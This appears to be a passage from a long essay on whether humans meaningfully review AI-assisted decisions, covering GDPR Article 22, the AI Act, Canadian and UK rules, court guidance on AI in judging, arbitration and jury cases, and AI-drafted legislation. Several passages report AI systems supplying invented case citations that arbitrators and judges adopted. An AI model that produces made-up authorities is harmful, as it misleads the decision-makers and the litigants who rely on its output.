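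Most disputes over Article 22 concern the word "solely". Under guidance that European data protection regulators endorsed in 2018, a token gesture by a human does not take a decision outside the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an organisation meets this standard, Article 22 does not apply, and the person affected cannot use it to demand human intervention. Organisations therefore have a reason to involve a human just enough to avoid the article.

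Whether Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies depends on what a system is for, regardless of how much a human contributes. It covers high-risk systems, including those that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and many credit-scoring and recruitment tools. According to Bauer, human overseers must know what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, read the results correctly, and be able to reject or reverse a result or shut the system down. The provider must design the system to make this possible, and the organisation that uses it must assign competent, trained staff with enough authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

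The EU has postponed these duties for benefits and credit systems until December 2027. Bauer points out that a regulator can see whether an agency assigned and trained an overseer, but finds it much harder to tell whether that person could catch a bad output.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy for federal departments that took effect in 2019, requires more human involvement when a decision's likely effects are more serious. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. At levels I and II, where the likely effects are modest and reversible, the system may decide alone. At levels III and IV, where the likely effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, people must intervene at specified points and a human must make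 the final decision. Departments must train the staff who oversee a system, but the directive does not set a minimum for the attention they give each case.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the word "solely" and defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling. Ministers can further define "meaningful" by regulation, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for this. For now, its meaning is largely a matter of judgment. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government innovation office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, recommends that human review be timely and competent as well as meaningful. The Act also permits many solely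 automated decisions that the EU restricts, if the person can contest them and obtain human intervention.

### When a score is already the decision

When one organisation calculates a result and another signs it, each can say that the other is responsible. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score to a bank, which refused the applicant a loan. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because any harm came from the bank's independent decision.

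In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The ruling depended on the fact that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The judges also wanted to close a gap in the rules on automated decisions. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, the company that had calculated it, would have owed the applicant no explanation under those rules.

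"Draws strongly" is far easier to apply than the *Morgan* test, because an outsider can count how often refusals follow low scores without knowing what any official thought. But if the scores are reliable, this count, like an approval rate, cannot distinguish a careful loan officer from a careless one. Mistakenly treating a careful officer's decisions as automated may be acceptable if applicants only gain an explanation and a second look, but the mistake would be much more serious if a court annulled all her decisions.

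Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning within a single public body. The national employment service had planned to use an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' prospects, but its advisers would formally have the last word. The court held that the advisers' formal authority did not settle the question and sent the case back for findings on how much the estimate would influence them.

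Dutch judges have looked more closely at the role of human reviewers. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that the ride-hailing company Ola was deducting money from drivers' earnings for invalid trips without human involvement. In a separate case, the court accepted Uber's explanation that employees had reviewed the evidence against drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2023. It put the burden of proof on Uber and concluded that the company had not shown its employees' role to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not established how qualified they were.

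### Two hundred refusals a day

Suppose a caseworker receives 200 AI-prepared benefit refusals a day, changes two and approves the rest. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day she has two minutes and fifteen seconds for each. The table lists the further facts that would matter in each legal system.

| Rule | Facts that matter | Who could obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* (US) | Whether the law requires a hearing, and whether she weighed the evidence herself | The claimant can get the official record, but can rarely question the caseworker |
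| *Pintarich* (Australia) | Whether she reached a conclusion on the claim | Mainly the agency, which can call her as a witness |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Her authority and competence, and how strongly she relies on the drafts | The claimant can request information about the system's logic; the data protection authority can demand internal records |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Her training and authority, and whether the software lets her understand and override the drafts | Mainly regulators; the claimant can ask the agency to explain the AI's role |
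| Canadian directive | The system's impact level, and whether she makes the final decision | Anyone can read the published assessment; workload figures may take an access-to-information request |
| UK Act | Whether her involvement was meaningful, and how far the refusal relied on profiling | The regulator can demand records; the claimant can request her own data |

Unlike Celantano, the caseworker meant to refuse these claims. A claimant in Australia could still argue that someone who clicks "approve" without reading hasn't reached a real conclusion about the claim. In Canada, the department could say that a human made every final decision, and the directive's wording would give the claimant little basis for a reply. The claimant's best argument would be under the GDPR or the UK Act, where the agency would find it hard to show meaningful human involvement after 198 approvals out of 200 at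 that speed.

The change rate alone would not be enough, since perhaps only two of the 200 drafts were wrong. If ten were wrong, she missed at least eight, and about 4% of the refusals she approved were unjustified. No test in the table depends directly on this error rate, although the rate comes closest to measuring whether her involvement protects anyone. An auditor could estimate it by having someone decide 100 of the approved cases from scratch. If the true error rate is 4%, the chance of finding no errors in that sample is under 2%. At 14 minutes a case, the time law students needed for the Los Angeles debt files, the audit would take about 23 hours.

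### Which evidence is workable

Written reasons used to be fairly good evidence that an official had thought about the case. One who explained why a particular medical report did not support a claim had probably read the report. An AI system can now produce equally specific reasons in seconds, so they are little evidence that the person who signs them considered the case. The claimant can still compare the reasons with her own documents and find mistakes.

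Time records are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. If a benefit file were as long as the average Los Angeles debt file, 55 pages, the caseworker would have about two and a half seconds a page, and a court could conclude without her testimony that she had not read it. But a record of 20 minutes shows only that the file was open. Some staff will leave files open while they do other work if they know they are being timed.

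A detailed log could record which documents the caseworker opened, whether she opened them before seeing the draft, and what she changed. The logs the AI Act requires mostly cover the system's operation and may show little about what she read. Organisations that use high-risk systems must normally keep those logs for at least six months, so the logs may no longer exist if a claimant's appeal takes a year.

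Disclosure to individuals has a different weakness, because a claimant usually sees only her own file. A two-minute review might mean that her case was easy, and only records from many cases would show that every review took two minutes. Journalists with access to company records revealed Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim, which an individual patient could hardly have calculated. Regulators and groups of claimants are better placed to collect such evidence.

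The law on explanations has improved for individuals in the EU. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their personal data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. An explanation helps to expose a bad score, but it does not reveal how long anybody spent reviewing it. Courts may also have to punish companies that withhold information. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had not given two drivers information about automated decisions, as the appeal court had ordered.

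The most workable approach is probably to make the agency prove that a human was meaningfully involved, as the Amsterdam appeal judges in effect did with Uber. The agency controls the software and can easily record the caseworker's steps. If courts treated missing records as a sign that nobody had reviewed the case, agencies would gain nothing by not keeping them. Planting errors to see whether caseworkers catch them would provide better evidence than logs, but an agency has little reason to run a test whose results claimants could use against it. A legislature that wants such tests would have to require them.

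Courts also need a sanction, and annulling decisions one at a time is a weak one. After the Supreme Court voided Wallace's order, he reopened the proceedings and in 1939 set the same rates as before for the disputed years. The Court upheld those rates in 1941, eight years after the original order. A claimant who wins an annulment may similarly be refused again in a better-documented decision.

Annulling a whole year's refusals would be a much greater threat. The caseworker would approve more than 40,000 of them, and reconsidering them at 14 minutes each would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly six years of her working time. Judges would be reluctant to order this without strong evidence, such as an audit showing that many of the refusals were wrong.

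Annulment can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. If every unread approval were void, an agency could withdraw benefits by proving that its staff had not read the files, much as the tax office did to Pintarich. Article 22 largely avoids this because it gives the right to the person affected, and the agency cannot invoke it against her.

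## Judges, juries and arbitrators

A judge usually has to publish reasons that a higher court can read, so courts have had less cause than agencies to ask who wrote a decision. But since 2022, several countries have drawn up rules on what judges may not leave to AI.

### Where court rules draw the line

Most of these rules require a judge to decide the case but let AI help with nearly everything before that. A December 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes, and allows judges to use its output only for reference. It also encourages courts to use AI to help draft judgments and to flag those that deviate from the usual result. A judge who expects a superior to ask about a flagged judgment has a reason to decide as the software would have. The opinion is a policy document for the lower courts and lacks the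 legal force of the court's formal judicial interpretations.

Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law but are not binding by themselves. The Act's binding provisions class an AI tool as high-risk if it is meant to help courts research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case. Courts may use such tools if they and the suppliers meet the Act's requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. The EU has postponed those requirements until December 2027. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a separate body with 46 member states, would guarantee access to a human judge and ensure that AI output never binds a judge.

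India's rules were also still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi-language news site Jagran (2026). The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would forbid courts to reach any judgment, order or finding through an algorithm alone, or solely on the basis of AI-generated material. "Solely" has the same weakness here as in the GDPR, although the draft adds that judges must independently evaluate AI output on sentencing and other questions they have to decide. It would ban AI risk scores altogether, including for bail, where many American judges use them. Officers would have to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but the responsible officer could skip this step by recording reasons. The draft presumes in favour of adoption, so an authority that refused to allow an AI tool would also have to record its reasons. The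 rules will bind a court only once the relevant chief justice brings them into force.

Italy and Quebec apply the human requirement earlier, to the reasoning behind a decision. Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. The statute binds every Italian court but does not specify what happens to a judgment that breaches it. It also does not expressly forbid AI drafts, so a magistrate who reads one and agrees with each step could argue that she has made all the decisions herself.

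Quebec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* bar judges from using AI to draft reasons or assess evidence. The preamble starts from the principle that judging is a fundamentally human function. But the courts' press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes the guidelines as recommendations, needed particularly while courts lack a secure AI tool of their own. The restrictions may therefore change once courts have one. The Commissariat à la magistrature fédérale's list of AI projects in Canadian courts already includes a pilot that helps judges with drafting, research and translation.

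### Rulings on suspected delegation

In April 2026 Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award after concluding that he had handed his decision to AI. It was the first publicly reported ruling of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), concerned a care home that wanted about C$1.2 million from the public health authority for the period before its first resident arrived. The authority refused to pay in 2021. The care homes' association did not give formal notice of the dispute until August 2024, although its agreement with the government allowed only 90 days. After a half-day hearing in July 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

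Jeanniot had cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier award to show that such a time limit was valid. Translated extracts published by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) show that none of these sources could be found and that the references for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The health authority argued that without expert evidence the court should not conclude that Jeanniot had used AI. Justice Martin Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities. He found that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and had failed to review the result. Sookman traces the ruling to the principle that whoever decides must hear the parties, which the US Supreme Court had applied in the first *Morgan* case.

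There is little doubt that Jeanniot failed to check the text, but it is less certain that AI decided the claim. He could easily have concluded for himself that a notice sent almost three years after the refusal had missed a 90-day limit, and then asked a chatbot for authorities. Sheehan answered that a party could reasonably believe a proper look at the case law would have made Jeanniot reconsider. Sheehan added that a judgment with some false references, or with AI help on a minor point, need not be treated the same way.

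The care homes would probably have lost without the invented citations. Quebec courts may not review the merits of an award or annul it for misreading the law, so even a surprising or legally fragile award stands. If the AI had cited five real decisions that Jeanniot had never opened, the care homes would have had almost no evidence of delegation. As AI systems invent fewer authorities, invented citations will less often be available as proof, even if more arbitrators delegate.

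A South African court faced similar evidence in *FJL v TGO* (2026) but made no finding that anyone had used AI. A divorced father had tried to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily on the bench, ruled that they should stay, and then ordered that his ruling take effect while the father appealed. The father's lawyers identified eleven discrepancies in the second judgment, and the mother's lawyers accepted the list. The acting judge had given wrong references for real cases, attributed passages to cases that did not contain them, and cited a non-existent case against Volkswagen in five paragraphs. He had also wrongly credited some references to the mother's barrister.

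Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order and declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself and she thought it improper to ask him privately. She would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". Instead, she upheld the order by applying the real law to the facts herself. She also held that the acting judge had a case of professional misconduct to answer. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, reports that her judgment was to go to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers.

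Opperman's remarks on delegation do not bind later courts, because the other two judges did not join them and the result did not depend on them. Her remedy worked well for this father, who had an automatic right of appeal and so got a fresh decision from judges who had considered the case. Someone who needs permission to appeal, or cannot afford to, would not get a fresh decision.

The Supreme Court of India has been far stricter. In a ruling of July 2, 2026, which Opperman quotes, it set aside a tribunal's decision and declared that a decision is void if "even an iota" of hallucinated material enters it, whether or not the material affected the outcome. This gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But the rule would also void a sound judgment over one false footnote, and it would not stop a judge from signing an accurate AI draft without reading it.

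Litigants in the United States cannot get damages from a judge for using AI to decide their case. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, a suit by a man who alleged that a state judge had relied wholly on AI to decide his case (Reason reproduces the main passage of the ruling). He argued that an order issued without human thought was not a "judicial act" and so fell outside the absolute immunity that protects judges from civil claims. Judge Gloria Navarro considered the type of act rather than the thinking behind it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so the immunity applied whether or not the allegation was true.

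The US Supreme Court applied this immunity to worse conduct in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), where a judge had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing and without notifying her. The immunity exists so that judges can rule without fear of being sued by whoever loses. Volokh, who reported the Nevada ruling, points out that such objections can still go to a state appeal court or a disciplinary body. But Navarro's approach differs sharply from that of the Australian judges in *Pintarich*, who held that there was generally no decision without a mental process.

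### Clerks and copied judgments

Many American judges have a clerk write the first draft of most opinions, a practice that long predates AI. Outsiders rarely learn who wrote which sentence. Courts tolerate this because they assume the judge has decided the case and directs the clerk.

Milo himself wrote such a draft in 1999, as an arbitrator's assistant. He based the first version of an award on the arbitrator's views and instructions, and the arbitrator then revised it substantially. The losing company discovered this from the itemised bill and alleged improper delegation. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. The court said the ultimate question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". The arbitrator had formed his views before Milo began drafting. By contrast,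 a judge who asks an AI system to draft a ruling from the case file, without first telling it the result, sees a proposed answer before she has reached her own.

Some judges have copied their findings from the parties. In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas* (1964), the trial judge had adopted the winning side's findings word for word. The US Supreme Court disapproved, but held that such findings were formally the judge's and would stand if the evidence supported them, even though they were "not the product of the workings of the district judge's mind".

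The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Anderson had sued a North Carolina town for sex discrimination after it chose a younger man to run its recreation programme. The trial judge told both sides that she had won and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The town had a chance to object, and the judge's final version differed from the draft in places. An appeals court distrusted findings produced this way and reversed his decision, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. The Court held that even findings copied verbatim are the trial court's own, and that an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong.

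Canada's leading case involved much heavier copying. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a judge had awarded about C$4 million to a mother and her son, who suffered brain damage at birth. The judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost entirely from the family's written submissions, without acknowledgment. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The hospital and doctors had to show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not put his mind to the issues. He had rejected some of the family's main arguments, which suggested that he had considered the issues. In the English case *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), the judge took 94% of the words of his judgment from one side's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal criticised him but let the result stand.

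In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a US appeals court sent a case back because the trial judge had adopted almost all of an opinion that the winning side had drafted. It held that judges must explain their own reasoning and that a party's proposed opinion is a poor substitute for this.

Appeal seemed an adequate safeguard in most of these cases because the higher court could check the copied text against the evidence. It worked in *Cojocaru*, where the Supreme Court of Canada went through the findings itself and overturned the liability of everyone except one doctor. Appeal is weaker protection against factual mistakes. Under *Anderson*, an appeals court must accept any plausible finding, even if it would have weighed the evidence differently, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. If a judge adopts an AI draft based on the transcript, what she saw may not have influenced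 the findings at all, but the appeals court will still defer to those findings.

Copied submissions are also easier to detect than an AI draft. Anyone could count the 321 copied paragraphs in *Cojocaru* by comparing the judgment with a document in the court file, which also held the other side's version of events. An AI draft can't be compared with the judgment unless the court keeps it. Courts could require judges to save such drafts under seal and let an appeal court open them if it had good reason. Many judges would object that this invades the secrecy of their deliberations, and the objection has some merit, since few would want their clerks' drafts kept either.

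### Tests of AI as a judge

In 2024, the Supreme Court advocate Adam Unikowsky tested Claude 3 Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic, by giving it the briefs from 37 of the Court's cases. It reached the Court's result in 27, only about two more than if it had always answered "reverse", because the Court reverses roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews. Unikowsky was more impressed by the quality of the model's reasoning, and he sometimes preferred its answer to the Court's.

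Controlled experiments can show what influences a judge's decision. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which should have been legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent favoured him. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction was 45 percentage points higher when the defendant was unsympathetic. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

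Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much as law students had done in a similar test. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, with little success. They concluded that it was a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules without regard to sympathy or consequences.

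*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up paper, tested AI models on an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law governed a car accident. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Some older models did no better than the judges. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because some of them had to apply a flexible standard, under which a judge may have good reasons to depart from the expected answer. The case also came as a short, tidy written file with no witnesses to assess.

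Jonathan Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, found that the models he tested often changed their answers to questions of legal interpretation when he reworded the question without changing its meaning. Newer models may be more consistent. If they are not, a clerk who types the question can influence the answer through its wording, and a judge who reads only the answer will not notice.

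The model decided alone in Posner and Saran's experiments, so they do not measure how a judge would treat its draft. They do suggest that if judges stopped reading drafts closely, sympathetic defendants would lose a benefit that the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment gave them without admitting it, and unsympathetic defendants would gain. Some people would call that an improvement. A judge who wanted to show mercy would also have to justify it against a competent draft that followed precedent, and the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment evidently did not usually give such reasons.

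### Juries

The US Constitution guarantees a jury in serious criminal cases and in many civil ones. By statute, federal jurors must be adult citizens who have lived in the district for at least a year and know enough English to serve. Software therefore cannot qualify, and no court has had to consider whether it could. The practical risk is that human jurors will ask a chatbot how to decide the case.

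Jurors give no reasons for a verdict, so an invented citation cannot reveal that they used AI. The law also protects the secrecy of their deliberations. American courts generally refuse to hear jurors testify about them, and in *Tanner v. United States* (1987) the Supreme Court applied this rule even to allegations that jurors had been drinking and taking drugs during the trial. Courts make an exception for outside information and outside influence. It would probably cover a chatbot's view of the evidence, as it does internet research, but someone would first have to discover and report that a juror had consulted one.

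A juror with a phone could consult a chatbot in the jury room or outside it. English law treated the two places differently in *R v Young* (1995), where several jurors in a murder trial used a makeshift Ouija board at their hotel to ask one of the victims who had killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. It could investigate only because the séance took place at the hotel, since the law barred it from asking what happened in the jury room.

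Jurors can be punished for doing their own research. In 2012 an English court jailed Theodora Dallas, a university lecturer, for six months because she had looked up a defendant online and told other jurors what she found. Another juror had reported her. Parliament has since made such research a crime with a maximum sentence of two years. But a juror who asks a chatbot at home to explain "reasonable doubt", and tells nobody, is unlikely to be caught. If each juror independently had a 5% chance of doing this, about 46% of twelve-person juries would include at least one who had.

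A juror's use of a chatbot matters less than a judge's, because eleven other jurors can challenge the juror's view. That protection weakens if several jurors have consulted the same model and share its opinion, each believing that the others reached it independently. American prosecutors also generally cannot appeal an acquittal, so a wrongful one usually cannot be corrected that way.

A few people have openly tried replacing jurors with AI. In October 2025 the law school of the University of North Carolina staged a mock robbery trial in which the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok served as the jury. They received the evidence through a live transcript, which gave them the witnesses' words but not their faces or tone of voice. The audience could then watch the whole deliberation, which is almost never possible with a human jury. One staged case could not establish how accurate such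 a jury would be.

A defendant may give up the right to a jury and be tried by a judge alone. In federal court, this requires the consent of the prosecution and the judge. No rule yet lets anyone choose to be tried by an AI system instead. Parties to private disputes have much more freedom to design the procedure, and they can already make a choice close to that one.

### An arbitrator the parties choose

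The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. Milo describes it as a service for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI summarises their submissions, and the parties check the summary for accuracy. The AI then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises.

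Jeanniot's parties had not agreed to any of this, and the outcome in Quebec would probably have been different if they had. The human arbitrator remains partly for legal reasons. French domestic arbitration law, for instance, allows only a natural person to serve.

Having the parties check the summary is a clever safeguard because each will look for omissions that hurt its own case. A builder who is owed money, for example, will notice if his main invoice is missing. Only the human arbitrator checks the step from the summary to the award. Much of the saving presumably comes from the arbitrator spending fewer hours on the file, so the association has the same reason as any agency to test whether its reviewers catch bad drafts.

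Consent is much more meaningful when two building firms choose the service after a dispute has arisen than when a customer accepts an arbitration clause in a company's standard terms. American courts generally enforce such clauses, so if companies wrote AI arbitration into them, a customer could give up a jury and accept an AI-drafted award just by agreeing to the terms.

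## Legislators and the people or machines that write their bills

People criticize judges for signing text that somebody else wrote, but they don't expect legislators to draft their own laws. Few legislators did so before AI, and many vote on bills they have not read in full.

### From an idea to a vote

The sponsor of a bill in the US House of Representatives may not have written any of the text the House votes on. A bill often starts with a request from a constituent, a government agency or a lobbyist. An aide turns the request into a memo or rough draft, or forwards the lobbyist's text. Lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan drafting service, then put it into statutory language. After a member introduces the bill, it goes to a committee, whose staff may replace the whole text before the committee's members debate and amend it. Party leaders decide whether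 the bill reaches the floor and sometimes merge it with other bills.

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel prepared 30,494 bills in the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026). It also prepared 21,484 amendments. Together, that would be more than six documents per week for each of the 78 lawyers it had in 2025. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025), the head of the office asked for $18.4 million for the following fiscal year, or roughly $700 per document at that rate.

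In 2013 the law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman published a survey of 137 congressional staff who draft legislation, drawn from both parties and both chambers. The staff said that committee aides negotiated the policy and the Legislative Counsel's lawyers wrote much of the text. They also said that members were more likely to read a summary or committee report than the bill itself. Drafters may overestimate their own importance, but they had little reason to invent the members' reading habits.

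In Britain the government drafts most of the bills that become law. Officials in a ministry work out the policy, the ministry's lawyers write instructions, and specialists in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel draft the text. Most members of Parliament don't see a bill until it is finished, and ministers propose most of the successful amendments.

A legislative vote is more than ceremonial if the members would have stopped or changed a bad bill. If a vote were ceremonial whenever somebody else had written the bill, nearly all legislative votes would be ceremonial.

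### Bills that lobbyists write

A 2013 bank bill shows how closely legislators can follow a lobbyist's text. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required banks to move some trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset, out of units covered by federal deposit insurance. Citigroup wanted to keep more of that trading in the insured bank. The New York Times found that the bank's suggestions appeared in more than 70 lines of a House committee's 85-line bill, and that two crucial paragraphs matched the bank's nearly word for word. The House passed the bill by 292 votes to 122.

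Many groups write model bills, which are ready-made texts for legislators to introduce. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used the two newspapers' software to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all fifty states over eight years. It found at least 10,000 that were almost entirely copies, and more than 2,100 of those became law.

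The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation, but 20 did not know where their bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had sponsored or co-sponsored 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator, but was the main sponsor of only one. Colleagues had recruited him as a co-sponsor with short memos that did not include the bill's wording or name its author. Thirteen of the bills became law. When the reporters told him more about them, he said he would reconsider his support for two.

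Farrell (2019), in *The Lavatories of Democracy*, disputes a claim by one of the reporters that nobody had measured this before, pointing to earlier work by political scientists. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, looked for shared concepts and wording in state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that 10,370 introduced bills (about 0.8% of the total) and 1,573 enacted ones (about 0.7%) derived from the business proposals they had collected.

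The newspapers' figure comes to about 1% of the bills they searched, so the two studies broadly agree. Model bills made up no larger a share of enacted laws than of introduced bills, which suggests that legislatures were no more likely to pass them than other bills. But a count of bills understates the influence of model bills, because a law that limits what injured people can recover counts the same as one that names a bridge. Neither search could find private drafts like Citigroup's unless the researchers had a copy.

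### Where time and staff are short

The best evidence on which legislators copy bills concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) reports that companies then paid between $7,000 and $25,000 a year to belong, while legislators paid $50. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who became governor, recalled that he would take ideas home from ALEC's meetings, "disguise them a little bit", and declare them his own.

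Hertel-Fernandez compared a leaked internal list of 231 laws that states had based on ALEC bills in 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year. The median state had enacted three of these laws. His statistical model controlled for ideology and for whether legislators drew their support from business or labour. It predicted 14 ALEC laws in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, relative to campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two where they spent the most.

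He found a similar pattern among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Committee leaders usually have more staff and expertise than other members. Members with no committee leadership post were predicted to rely on ALEC for 17% of the bills they introduced or sponsored, compared with 7% for those with three or more posts. Among the most conservative members, the figures were 35% and 10%, but he detected no difference among the most liberal. A shortage of staff apparently increased reliance on ALEC mainly among legislators who already agreed with it.

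These are correlations from a single year, and they rely on ALEC's own record of its successes, although Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the claimed laws in the ten states he checked. Voters who want a small, part-time legislature may also want laws that favour business. Hertel-Fernandez's later work with Kashin helps address the single-year limitation. It covers 19 years and again finds more copying where legislatures lack full-time members and staff.

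Legislators' accounts suggest that the link is at least partly causal. Gene Whisnant of Oregon called ALEC "a great resource" for a member whose staff consisted of his wife half-time and an aide three days a week. In 1981 a Virginia legislator, Lawrence Pratt, complained that nobody could read more than 1,600 complicated documents in a five-week session (about 64 every working day). Patrick Hope, who co-chaired Virginia's progressive caucus, said that even its members sometimes introduced ALEC bills because they had heard only one side and had no staff to research the other.

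### What made the vote count

In 2017 and 2018, Colorado's legislature rejected an ALEC bill that its sponsor could not explain. The Asbestos Transparency Act would have required people with asbestos-related cancer to seek money from compensation trusts before suing companies. Seeking money from the trusts can take months or a year, and many of these patients die within a year of diagnosis. The sponsor, Jerry Sonnenberg, told a committee that he relied on "my experts". One of them, Mark Behrens, was co-chairman of ALEC's civil justice task force and a paid consultant to the legal reform arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. A Democrat on the committee questioned Behrens about the bill's technical language, called the bill "a gift to defendants" and voted against it. At least 32 states considered the bill, and 12 passed it.

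Sonnenberg contributed little beyond his name, but the vote was real because somebody with a reason to oppose the bill had read it. The other members could then follow whichever side they trusted. Parties usually work this way. A member who votes as her party advises has not examined the bill, but a party specialist who has can protect her from a bad draft. This protection fails when the specialists on both sides depend on the same lobbyist, or when no party sees a reason to object.

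Independent drafting staff are a limited safeguard. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office told the reporters that the office itself often copies from model bills. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the legislature's lawyers a document almost identical to a think tank's bill on campus speech and asked them to have it "drafted as stated". Such lawyers can make a bill do what its sponsor intends, but they have no authority to question that aim. Committee researchers who answer to members are better placed to question it.

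Voters can also overrule the legislature. In 2018 Arizonans voted 65% to 35% to reject a law, derived from model legislation, that extended private-school vouchers to all pupils. Within hours, two of the groups behind the idea said they would keep proposing it, and in 2022 the legislature adopted universal vouchers. Murt and Sonnenberg faced little risk of losing an election, since few voters ever learn who wrote a bill.

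The Citigroup provision shows how to bypass a legislature's usual checks. The Senate never took up the 2013 bill. In December 2014 congressional leaders put the provision into a spending bill of about 1,600 pages, and it became law. Members who objected to the provision could vote no only by risking a government shutdown. Whoever sets the agenda has more power when rejecting a proposal would have such bad consequences.

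### Laws and regulations drafted with AI

In October 2023 the 36 members of the city council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked it, in 49 words, for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter and a penalty he had not thought of, which excused the owner from the water bill if the city missed the deadline. Rosário kept both additions and told nobody that he had used ChatGPT until the ordinance was in force, because he feared his colleagues would reject it for that reason alone.

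American legislators started disclosing similar uses around the same time. In 2023 Clyde Vanel, a New York assemblyman, used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements, and Congressman Ro Khanna used ChatGPT for parts of a federal bill. Alexander Kolodin of Arizona used ChatGPT in 2024 for part of a bill on political deepfakes, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

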